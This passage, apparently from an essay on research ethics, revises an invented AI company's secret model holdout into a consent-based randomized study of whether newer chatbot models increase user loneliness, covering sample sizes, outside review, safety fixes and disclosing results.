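Statistical comparisons can't reliably detect very rare harms in a small group. Among 12,500 people, a harm that affects one in 10,000 each month will occur about five times in four months, which is too few to compare two versions. Someone therefore has to examine each serious case promptly. If the old model seems to have contributed to the harm and the company can't fix the fault at once, the company should end the study.

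People in the old-model group also need a way to leave it. If a fifth of them switch to the new model, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth, and the company needs about 1.6 times as many people to detect it. That increase is modest, provided that the company keeps collecting results from those who switch and counts them under the version it first assigned.

Telling people afterwards which version they used barely affects the study, because the company already has the data. Akbulut and colleagues told all their participants, including those who dropped out, and let them ask to have their data permanently removed. If people on one version deleted their data more often, the results could be biased, but the company could at least report how many in each group had done so. Disclosure may make users suspicious of the next study, or more willing to join it if the company treated them well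 in this one.

### A revised protocol for the invented company

The company in the invented case wanted to know whether its newer models make people lonelier. It could ask more precisely whether the models it releases from March onwards make adults at least one point lonelier by July than the January model would, and whether it will change them if they do. The company can answer that question with an opt-in group, so it no longer needs to secretly withhold newer models from a million people.

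1. In February, a reviewer from outside the product team approves the plan. The company invites 2.5 million randomly chosen adults, leaving out accounts that probably belong to minors and people it already has reason to think are at risk. In the invitation, it explains that some volunteers will stay on an older model until July, what they may miss, and that they can leave at any time without losing the assistant.
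2. If 1% of them agree, the company has 25,000 volunteers. It randomly assigns half to stay on the January model and half to get each new model when it comes out. Everyone receives the same discount, and nobody learns their group until the end, unless they ask to leave or the style of the model gives it away.
3. In March, everyone outside the study gets the new model over the usual few weeks, in random order. The company compares early and late recipients and checks whether the volunteers reacted in the same way during those weeks. A large difference would be a warning that the volunteers are unusual.
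4. In April, all users get the safety fix on the same day, including the 12,500 on the January model. The company has tested the fix on that model first. If it doesn't work there, those volunteers move to a version where it does, even if that ends the comparison.
5. At the end of each month from March to June, the reviewer checks loneliness in both groups, and the looser threshold applies if the January model looks worse. A serious incident goes to the reviewer within a day.
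6. In July, after a final survey and a week's warning, the remaining volunteers move to the current model if it is safe to do so. Anyone who might stay longer has to agree again.
7. The company tells all 25,000 people which model they had and what it found, including those who left early. It publishes the results even if they are embarrassing.

The protocol gives everyone the April fix. It withholds the newer models from one eightieth as many people as the original plan did, and all of them have agreed to this.

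The company gives up some precision in return. With 5% of a million people answering a questionnaire, the original holdout could have detected an effect of a quarter of a point on the loneliness scale, whereas the new study can reliably detect only effects of about a point or more. If the company would act differently on a quarter-point effect, it would need 16 times as many volunteers, or 400,000, with 200,000 of them on the old model. It would have to invite 40 million people, unless a better offer persuaded more than 1% to accept.
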